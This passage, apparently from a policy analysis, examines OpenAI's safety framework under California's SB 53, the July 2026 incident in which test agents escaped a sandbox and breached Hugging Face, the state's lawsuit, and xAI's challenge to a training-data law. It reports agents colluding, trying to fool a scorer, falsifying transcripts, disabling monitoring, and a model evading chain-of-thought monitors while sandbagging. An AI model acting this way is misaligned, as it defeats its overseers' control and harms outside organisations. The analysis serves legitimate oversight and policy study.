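| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Only AI self-improvement | Tests of self-improvement, alignment and monitoring |

For cyber offense, the missing tier hardly matters, because OpenAI defines Critical and Tier 3 in almost the same words. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, so a reader who compares the definitions can infer that it belongs in Tier 3.

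As evidence for the rating, the card also describes a test in which Astra took 29 hours to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into a working attack. Experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, so OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The outside testing company Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests, but OpenAI still gave Astra the higher rating.

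Loss of control is harder to infer. OpenAI defines it as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of this risk. That is largely right, although the older framework does cover self-improvement, which OpenAI now treats as one possible cause of losing control.

The tiers for loss of control depend on how capable a model is and how well it can deceive the people monitoring it. In Tier 1, a model behaves deceptively only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. In Tier 2, it can do complex work about as well as a human expert and reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). In Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it has escaped human control.

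The Astra card gives readers mixed evidence for choosing a tier. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of these cases, compared with nearly all for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model secretly tried to underperform.

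However, Astra failed to hide complex reasoning from a monitor that could see its full record. In a test where OpenAI told Astra to break into part of the testing system, a similar monitor caught every successful attack. Without that instruction, Astra never attacked that part, while GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting did so in 55% of attempts.

These results suggest that Astra may belong in Tier 2, but a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI agrees or even considered the question. A published tier would have shown how OpenAI weighed Astra's seemingly better behavior against the greater difficulty of monitoring it.

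### What OpenAI promised about the tiers

Forlini describes the new framework as a commitment to assess every model in four categories, assign a tier in each, and apply particular safeguards at each tier. OpenAI's wording is looser. The company says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable." It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks it can often address better by monitoring a model after release. It says the tiers for loss of control, except those for self-improvement, may change substantially. It also does not list the safeguards for each tier.

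Some other wording is firmer. Covered models undergo tests before release for signs that they may have reached a new tier, and OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It also states that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offense, weapons and loss of control. These passages commit OpenAI to using tiers internally for those three categories, though perhaps not to giving every model a formal tier in each.

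OpenAI does not expressly promise to publish the tiers. It says it records the results of its risk assessments in a model report, which it treats as SB 53's transparency report. It also says it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere. The Midas Project's case for publishing the tiers therefore depends partly on what SB 53 requires a transparency report to contain.

### Whether OpenAI broke the law

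California's SB 53 almost certainly applies to the newer document, because OpenAI calls it "our Frontier AI Framework" under that law. Following the Preparedness Framework instead would meet OpenAI's duty only where the two documents require the same thing.

The older document may still be binding too. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, and the Preparedness Framework also contains documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI says the two documents "together describe" its practices and refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details on how it decides to release models. A court might treat at least that appendix as part of the legal framework.

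OpenAI wrote most of its framework in the present tense, as a description of what it does. These descriptions should be binding, though OpenAI might argue that they are not promises. The statute requires companies to describe their approach and then comply with the document, and that duty would mean very little if companies could ignore their own descriptions.

OpenAI could meet this duty without publishing any tiers, as long as its staff did the tier analysis it described. If they skipped the analysis for loss of control, OpenAI would have to argue that the analysis was not "appropriate and practicable." That argument would be hard to defend for Astra, which OpenAI released less than two months after its own agents broke into another company's systems.

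OpenAI also had to summarize its risk assessments and their results in the transparency report, though not necessarily using the framework's labels. For cyber offense, the Critical rating and the accompanying evidence are probably enough to meet this requirement.

The requirement is harder for OpenAI to meet on loss of control, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. If OpenAI assessed this risk under its framework, it should have summarized the result, and if it made no assessment, it may have failed to follow the framework.

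OpenAI's best answer would be that the card's long sections on alignment and monitoring are the required summary under other headings. This is plausible, since the statute sets no format and the card has far more detail than most. But in the overview OpenAI mainly compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, concluding that Astra is better aligned but harder to monitor. That comparison alone doesn't show that Astra's risk is acceptable, because a model can be safer than its predecessor in one respect and still pose an unacceptable risk.

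The Midas Project's complaint is weakest on harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not cover and for which the framework has no tiers.

A sincere belief that it had complied would not excuse OpenAI for breaking its framework, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers only false or misleading statements. The exception could protect OpenAI's statement that it was "confident" in its compliance, even if that proved wrong, because the framework's loose wording gives the company a reasonable basis for its view.

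### The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, before the new framework existed, the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of missing safeguards, a more serious failure than missing labels. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model at issue, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that the Preparedness Framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

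OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI also said that its tests and experts' judgment indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

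This reply had two weaknesses. First, OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, but the Midas Project noted that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Second, OpenAI explained its reading of the rule only when it released the model the rule might have affected. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the documents did not seem ambiguous to him.

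A duty to comply constrains a company much less if the company can interpret an unclear rule in its own favor on release day. OpenAI could instead have amended its framework to mention long-range autonomy, but it would then have had to acknowledge and explain the change.

By September, OpenAI reported much stronger safeguards of the kind at issue in February. Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. OpenAI also monitored the model for misaligned behavior whenever it used tools, both internally and in the customer version. The September complaint is therefore mainly about what OpenAI told the public rather than whether it had safeguarded Astra.

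### Who could find out

Anyone can compare a published framework with a system card, and the Midas Project noticed the missing tiers this way. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately. The company says in its framework that it documents why it considers each model's risks acceptable and when that conclusion might no longer hold. Those records would probably show whether it assigned tiers, but SB 53 does not require OpenAI to publish them.

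OpenAI staff who have seen the records could report a suspected violation to the attorney general. European officials may also know more than the public, because the EU code requires companies to give their model reports to the AI Office. From 2028, an auditor under Illinois's law could check the records too.

California's attorney general could demand the records now. In February, the office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December, the office was not publicly known to have responded to the September allegation.

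The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November over the July break-in, alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies," which resembles a claim under SB 53. The state sued partly under California's unfair competition law, which covers business practices that violate other laws, so the attorney general could probably use that law to allege that OpenAI breached its framework.

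The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. If that is true, even the attorney general may need a long court fight to learn whether OpenAI assigned Astra a tier for loss of control.

### Why a vaguer framework would be safer for OpenAI

The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had described its tiers in some detail. xAI disclosed less, leaving the tiers in its June framework undefined, and avoided this kind of complaint.

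OpenAI could protect itself by publishing one line per category in each system card, with a reason whenever it had not assigned a tier. It could also delete the tiers and publish a justification. SB 53 allows a company to replace a clear rule with a vague one in this way, although it penalizes breaking the clear rule. A company's lawyers might prefer the second option because it would remove the risk of forgetting a label or having to defend a difficult judgment.

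The attorney general could address this problem by treating a missing label as minor when the card already gives the same information, and concentrating on whether OpenAI assessed loss of control. The law allows this distinction because penalties depend on severity. Ignoring broken promises instead would give companies little reason to keep the specific ones they have made.

Legislators could also require each transparency report to state whether the model meets each threshold in the company's framework, or to explain why the company reached no conclusion. This requirement would have settled most of the dispute over Astra, but it would not help with a company that sets no clear thresholds.

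## The July 2026 OpenAI break-in and incident reporting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in was the first serious test of SB 53's incident reporting. Cal OES said the law did not require a report, which was probably right given the facts public at the time. Outside investigators' findings later that summer made the answer less clear.

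### What happened and who knew

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It had also confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Some agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No injuries were reported.

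The facts came out over several months:

- In May, OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents, according to Mission Local. The California Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.
- On July 11, agents began attacking Hugging Face, and the attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face stopped it alone, days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, as KQED reported.
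- On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems.
- On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. It says it learned that it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.
- In early August, OpenAI staff gave more details at a security conference, including that the agents had collaborated through message boards, according to Fortune (2026).
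- On August 26, OpenAI and the evaluation nonprofit METR published separate reports.

The developer therefore learned of the attack from the victim. SB 53 could not have changed that, because its deadlines start only when a developer discovers an incident. The law also doesn't require a developer to warn a company that its agents have attacked, unless that company is the appropriate authority to notify in an emergency.

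### What METR's investigation added

Hugging Face and OpenAI at first believed that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the automated scorer so that they could fool it. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete.

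METR also reported that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, including some that recognized it was outside their assigned task.

The finding that matters most for SB 53 is that the agents falsified some transcripts of their work. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts to check for cheating, so they looked for ways to alter or delete them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

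The report is good evidence about the agents, but it cannot settle whether OpenAI was careless. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and collected about 1,300 transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded the irregular activity in May and a later incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded.

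OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about the text. A government investigator with legal powers would not have to make that compromise.

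According to The Decoder, METR had already called in July for companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. It had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

### Whether OpenAI had to report

Only one of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident can apply without actual harm:

| Kind of incident | Harm required | Did the break-in qualify? |
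|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Harm, though the required scale is unclear | Probably not |
| Loss of control over a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Deception of the developer | None | Uncertain |

The break-in involved two kinds of conduct that the statute associates with catastrophe: an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control. But the known damage was far below 50 serious injuries or $1 billion. A broad reading of "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" might still cover the exposed datasets. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, do not read it that way and rule out all three kinds of incident that require harm.

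That leaves deception, which requires the model to use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR answered that question in a report a month later. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the people supervising them. But the scorer belonged to OpenAI, and OpenAI's staff would need the same transcripts to find out what the agents had done.

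The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, so deception of OpenAI would meet this condition unless a court decided that a test for hacking is naturally also a test for deception. Arnold and Llerena think the condition is arguably met.

The last condition is the hardest to satisfy, because the deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." Arnold and Llerena point out that the break-in caused no physical injury and limited financial harm, so it was far from a mass disaster. The wording also seems to tie the risk to the deception rather than to the attack as a whole. A few altered lines in a transcript are little evidence of such risk by themselves. They are more worrying as part of a joint effort by hundreds of agents to escape detection, and a court could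 reasonably consider that context.

OpenAI therefore probably did not have to report the break-in, but METR's findings gave it a good reason to file a report as a precaution. No report is publicly known, but OpenAI may have filed one, since any report would be confidential.

Cal OES's position deserves less weight because its deputy director stated it 16 days before METR published evidence of falsified records. The agency later told Mission Local that legislators did not intend AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is true, but it does not address whether the agents deceived their developer.

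A later discovery may fit the definition better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this by deceiving the company during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

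New York and Illinois use the same definition, so a similar break-in after January 1, 2027, would raise the same doubts in those states. The company would have only 72 hours to resolve them.

Even a report under SB 53 would have given California less information than OpenAI gave the public, because the law requires little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Cal OES has no express power under SB 53 to demand that information.

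The break-in might also appear in OpenAI's regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. The text of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, expressly allows Cal OES to send incident reports to the governor, the Legislature and the federal government, but has no similar provision for these summaries. Arnold and Llerena think restricting such information makes little sense, because national security officials may be best able to act on it.

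### Other incidents that SB 53 misses

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. Reuters later tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these incidents.

The definition can also exclude deception of outsiders. Suppose a model escaped a company's test environment and sent the police a false tip about a murder. If the model didn't deceive the company itself and nobody was hurt, the company would probably not have to report this, because the statute covers only deception "against the frontier developer." If the model had been trained with too little computing power to count as a frontier model, SB 53 would encourage the company to report the incident but not require it,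 even if someone was hurt.

Late discovery is another weakness, and a shorter deadline would do little about it. If a company took two months to notice an incident, California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline would both start after those two months. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it identifies critical safety incidents, but it sets no minimum for monitoring. A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents to report than one that monitors them little.

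### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. In the complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, without the safeguards it uses in its public products, while assuring the public that it kept these experiments under strict control.

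The state also alleges a continuing problem in which OpenAI's agents have attacked databases of widely used computer code, public information websites, and foreign government databases containing health information. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The public learned the total through the state's investigation, not through SB 53's reporting system.

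The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Neither the caption nor Xinhua's summary of the claims mentions SB 53. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to show an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but it doesn't need to, because the Unfair Competition Law also bans fraudulent practices. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state generally has to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. Under SB 53, the statements would have to concern catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its framework, and OpenAI could defend them as reasonable and made in good faith.

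California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements separately for each customer. California also wants OpenAI to pay restitution and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Its request for court orders to stop the practices and remove the danger is probably the most important, since a judge could impose safety requirements that SB 53 leaves to the company.

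OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said it would continue to work constructively with the attorney general. Bonta's office, however, accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation.

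No court has ruled on the claims. The nuisance claim may be difficult because the law concerns rights shared by a community or many people, and the July attack hit one private company. The later incidents help the state argue that the danger is wider and has not ended. Pusateri's point about other laboratories is a weaker defense, since a practice can be unsafe even if the whole industry follows it, but it is a better argument for rules that apply to every laboratory.

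The suit could also make companies more cautious about what they publish. Boone notes that the complaint cites OpenAI's October report on disabled monitoring and a later research report that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. A broader reporting duty would reduce this disadvantage because less open companies would have to report too.

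### Proposals for wider incident reporting

OpenAI asked for a stronger law in August, before the state sued. It said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards," according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and conduct that could expose another company's confidential information. OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development, according to a news digest from the digital wallet company Cobo.

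These changes would probably have made the break-in reportable even though nobody was injured. Required monitoring would also address the late discovery of incidents, which a reporting deadline alone cannot do.

There are reasons to be wary of OpenAI's proposal. The Next Web notes that the company once fought SB 53. A large company may also support rules because it can follow them more cheaply than its smaller competitors, but this is less of a concern here because SB 53's incident duties apply only to companies that train frontier models, and few of those are small. The proposal's details would matter more, since a duty to monitor for "serious" incidents would achieve little if each company could decide what was serious.

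Arnold and Llerena propose going further by requiring companies to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results, as well as events that reveal unexpected capabilities or serious security failures. An agency would be able to refine the definitions by regulation and investigate incidents. To reduce the reporting burden, a company could send a brief notice first and a full account after dealing with the incident.

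The main objection is that Cal OES might receive more reports than it could use. Models often cheat on difficult tests, and few of those cases threaten anyone. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect unauthorized access to outside systems to become more frequent, and they list how to sort incident information among the decisions California has to make. One workable rule would require a report whenever a developer's model enters an outside system without permission. This rule would cover the break-in without requiring a company to decide first whether its model had been deceptive or how much the risk of catastrophe had increased. The existing deception category would still be needed for incidents that stay inside a company.

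State Senator Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in, and he is probably right. The bill would have required developers to report when a model acted autonomously without a user's request, or when their controls critically failed, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The state would still have had to judge the increase in risk, but it would not have had to find deception. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the bill's audits and safeguards could also have helped prevent such incidents. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom responded that the governor had signed SB 53, which the state had designed to be updated as threats change.

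### New laws and the November recommendations

California has enacted two laws on outside checking and published recommendations for stricter rules. The governor announced the recommendations on November 18, two days after the attorney general sued OpenAI. They came from the state's Government Operations Agency, which consulted Cal OES and four outside experts.

| Measure | Status on December 6, 2026 | Content |
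|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Signed into law | Framework for independent organizations that assess the safety and risks of AI models |
| AB 1405 | Signed into law | State registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity |
| Baseline safety standards | Recommended | The state, not each company, would set the minimum |
| Outside testing | Recommended | Independent tests and verification during training, development and use |
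| Wider incident reporting | Recommended | Companies would report more kinds of safety incidents |
| Shutdown powers | Recommended | Companies would prepare verified shutdown procedures, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| Limits on recursive self-improvement | Recommended | The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input |

Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405. As his office describes them, the two laws create a supply of qualified verifiers and auditors but do not require AI developers to hire any. Mandatory testing, if adopted as recommended, would create demand for them. California's auditor registry might be useful sooner in Illinois, where large frontier developers must hire auditors from 2028 but the state does not license auditors. Those on the registry would at least have met California's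 standards for independence.

Most of the recommendations would probably require new laws. SB 53 does not give any agency the power to set safety standards or shut down a model, and Cal OES cannot add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to decide whether to support the recommendations.

Companies now write their own rules. Baseline standards would address this, but if California set them too soon, it could lock weak or outdated practices into law. The state could start with areas where it already has evidence, such as how to isolate models during hacking tests and how quickly a company should notice that a model has escaped.

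An emergency shutdown order would have done little in July. OpenAI says it did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it, and by then Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion. State officials would have had nothing to base an order on. An order would be more useful against a company that knew about a continuing danger and refused to act, or needed more than a few days to regain control. It would not stop copies of a model that other people had already downloaded, and shutting down a widely used model could disrupt hospitals and businesses that depended on it.

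The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement is the hardest to define. Companies already use AI to help build new models, and a company could avoid a ban on development "without human input" by having an employee approve each step without understanding it. Regulators would need to see how a company makes its research decisions, which is much more than SB 53 now requires it to disclose.

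## xAI's lawsuit against California's training-data law

On December 29, 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The court's reasoning could affect the safety documents that SB 53 requires companies to publish, even though AB 2013 isn't a safety law.

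### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013 covers people and organizations that build or substantially modify generative AI systems for public use, even free ones, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). They must post a summary of the training data on their website before making a system available to Californians. The law also applies to systems released since January 1, 2022. It exempts systems used only for security and integrity or for operating aircraft, and national security systems available only to a federal entity.

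The summary must cover 12 topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces from the court's order:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- the number of data points, which may be a general range, and their types
- how the data serve the system's purpose
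- whether the data include intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information
- how and why the developer cleaned or modified the data
- when it collected the data and first used them
- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

None of these topics concerns what a model can do or how the developer tested it. What a company discloses about cleaning its data might occasionally reveal something about safety, for example if it removed research on dangerous pathogens.

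| | AB 2013 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Any size | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones |
| Subject | Training data | Mostly catastrophic risk |
| Main purpose | Helping consumers compare AI systems | Reducing catastrophic risk |
| Redaction of trade secrets | No provision for it | Allowed |
| Penalty | None of its own; the state would probably use the Unfair Competition Law | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |

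A startup that fine-tunes another company's published model and offers the result to the public would need to publish a training-data summary under AB 2013, but would have no duties under SB 53.

### What xAI and OpenAI published

xAI published a limited summary the day after it sued. It presented its legal arguments in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which cites the company's December 2025 frontier AI framework as the place where it made this disclosure.

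According to Popular AI, xAI names broad groups of sources, such as public internet data, third-party material and data from users. OpenAI's summary similarly lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and it dates the start of data collection to around 2018. An illustrator could not learn from either list whether a company had trained on a particular drawing, but AB 2013 doesn't expressly require that much detail.

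Anthropic has also published a summary. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes both Anthropic's and OpenAI's summaries as high-level, and OpenAI's as particularly general. If the attorney general accepts such summaries, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to reveal anything valuable. But the attorney general had issued no guidance by January on whether they are sufficient, and xAI says its own summary might not satisfy the state.

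### The trade-secret claim

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this clause. xAI argues that its secrets include its data sources, the size of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them. It gives the example of a developer that trains a model on legal material from court websites and less obvious sources. If rivals learned about the less obvious sources, they could use them too.

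xAI makes this argument in two ways. First, it says AB 2013 takes its property outright, because a secret loses its value once the owner can no longer keep others from knowing it. Second, it relies on a test in which courts weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. xAI began developing its models in spring 2023, before legislators introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, so it says it could not have expected to lose its secrets.

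That second argument is stronger for Grok-1, which xAI first released in November 2023, than for Grok 4, which it released more than nine months after the governor signed the law. In the Monsanto case, the Court rejected the claim for data the company had submitted when the law did not promise confidentiality.

California answered that AB 2013 requires only general descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Judge Jesus Bernal accepted the second point, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). In its complaint, xAI acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, but it never alleged that its own were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. xAI may be able to fix this, since courts can let a company describe its secrets in a sealed filing, and Bernal accepted that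 datasets could in principle be trade secrets.

### The free-speech claim and the three tests

The First Amendment's limits on compelled speech apply even to statements of fact. The outcome often depends on which of three tests a court applies:

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Required disclosure of factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service | The rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and does not burden the speaker unduly |
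| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Other rules on commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most rules that compel a particular message outside commerce | The interest is compelling and the rule is narrowly tailored to it |

In *Zauderer*, an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court let the state require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Courts usually uphold laws under the *Zauderer* test and strike them down under strict scrutiny.

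xAI wants strict scrutiny. It argues that AB 2013 dictates the content of its speech, and that the exemptions for security, aviation and defense favor some viewpoints over others. It also claims that California is trying to influence what Grok says by exposing data that the state considers biased. Even under a milder test, xAI says, the law fails because consumers care how a model performs and only competitors can use details about its data.

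Bernal rejected most of this. He found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information about products they might use. For example, before relying on a model's answers, someone might want to know whether the company had trained it on certain medical data. The wording about biased data that xAI quoted came from a labor federation's arguments for the bill, not from the statute or any legislator.

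The judge was inclined to see the required information as factual and uncontroversial, but he hesitated to apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has seldom used it outside misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, he concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to. He did not decide whether general summaries help consumers enough to justify the law.

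### The vagueness claim

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires, or if officials can enforce it arbitrarily. AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. xAI wrote that it could not tell whether to publish 100 words or 100 pages. It also asked in its complaint whether it could list "the Internet" as a source or had to name the Library of Congress, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*.

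Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint, and he thought the 12 topics gave enough guidance for now. Still, xAI's question about how much detail the law requires is reasonable. The attorney general could answer much of it by publishing a sample summary, which would also show whether compliance threatens any secrets.

### The appeal

In their briefs, xAI and California disagree mainly about which First Amendment test applies. In May 2026 xAI called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). California replied in July that the required information is "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The state wants the court to apply the lenient test rather than the intermediate test Bernal used.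 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, supports the state's position in a brief joined by a coalition of scholars and civil society groups (Transformer, *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*).

At the hearing on November 18, xAI asked the court to reverse Bernal's decision. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is hard for California because, if it is enough that some consumer might find a fact useful, the state could demand almost any information about a product.

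California's defenses also conflict, because more general summaries are less likely to expose xAI's secrets but are also less useful to consumers. A list as broad as "public internet data" would give a rival almost nothing, but it would not help a doctor choose between two models. Under *Central Hudson*, California has to show that the summaries actually serve consumers, so it needs a level of detail that helps them without exposing real secrets. This would be much easier under the lenient test.

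No Ninth Circuit decision was publicly known as of early December, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal ends. xAI could therefore lose the appeal and still win at trial with better evidence.

### Earlier rulings on X and climate disclosures

Two Ninth Circuit rulings show roughly which disclosures a state can require of companies. In 2024 the court ruled on a California law that required social media companies to report on their terms of service and content moderation, including whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X, which Elon Musk also owned, had sued. The court applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to report on these categories and found it probably unconstitutional. A company cannot easily explain what it considers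 disinformation without taking a position on a political controversy.

xAI relies heavily on this ruling, but AB 2013 differs from the social media law in an important way. A company can name its data sources without expressing an opinion about them.

The second ruling came on November 9, 2026, nine days before the xAI hearing. It concerned two climate laws, SB 253 and SB 261, that business groups had challenged. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes the outcome:

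| Required disclosure | Result |
|---|---|
| Emissions from sources the company owns or controls (Scope 1) | The state may require it |
| Emissions from the energy it buys (Scope 2) | The state may require it |
| Other indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers (Scope 3) | Probably unconstitutional |
| Report on climate-related financial risks | Probably unconstitutional |

This was also a decision about temporary relief, not a final ruling on either law. The results suggest that a state can more easily require a company to report measurable facts about its own operations than its views about future risks. Numerical disclosures can still be open to legal challenge, however. Scope 3 emissions, for example, have to be estimated from the activities of businesses and people the company does not control.

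AB 2013 seems closer to the rules on Scopes 1 and 2, because it mostly requires developers to disclose facts about their own data. Its requirement to explain how the data serve the system's purpose is more open to challenge. In July, a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low." That still seems plausible, but xAI can now cite the climate ruling as a recent example of the court blocking disclosure rules.

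### What the tests could mean for SB 53

No suit challenging SB 53 was publicly known in early December 2026, and no court has ruled on whether its disclosure duties are constitutional. The following analysis is therefore a prediction based on cases about other laws.

| Part of SB 53 | Closest comparison | Likely exposure to a First Amendment challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and supported languages | Ordinary product label | Very low |
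| Extent of outside evaluation | Direct emissions | Low |
| Test result | Direct emissions | Fairly low |
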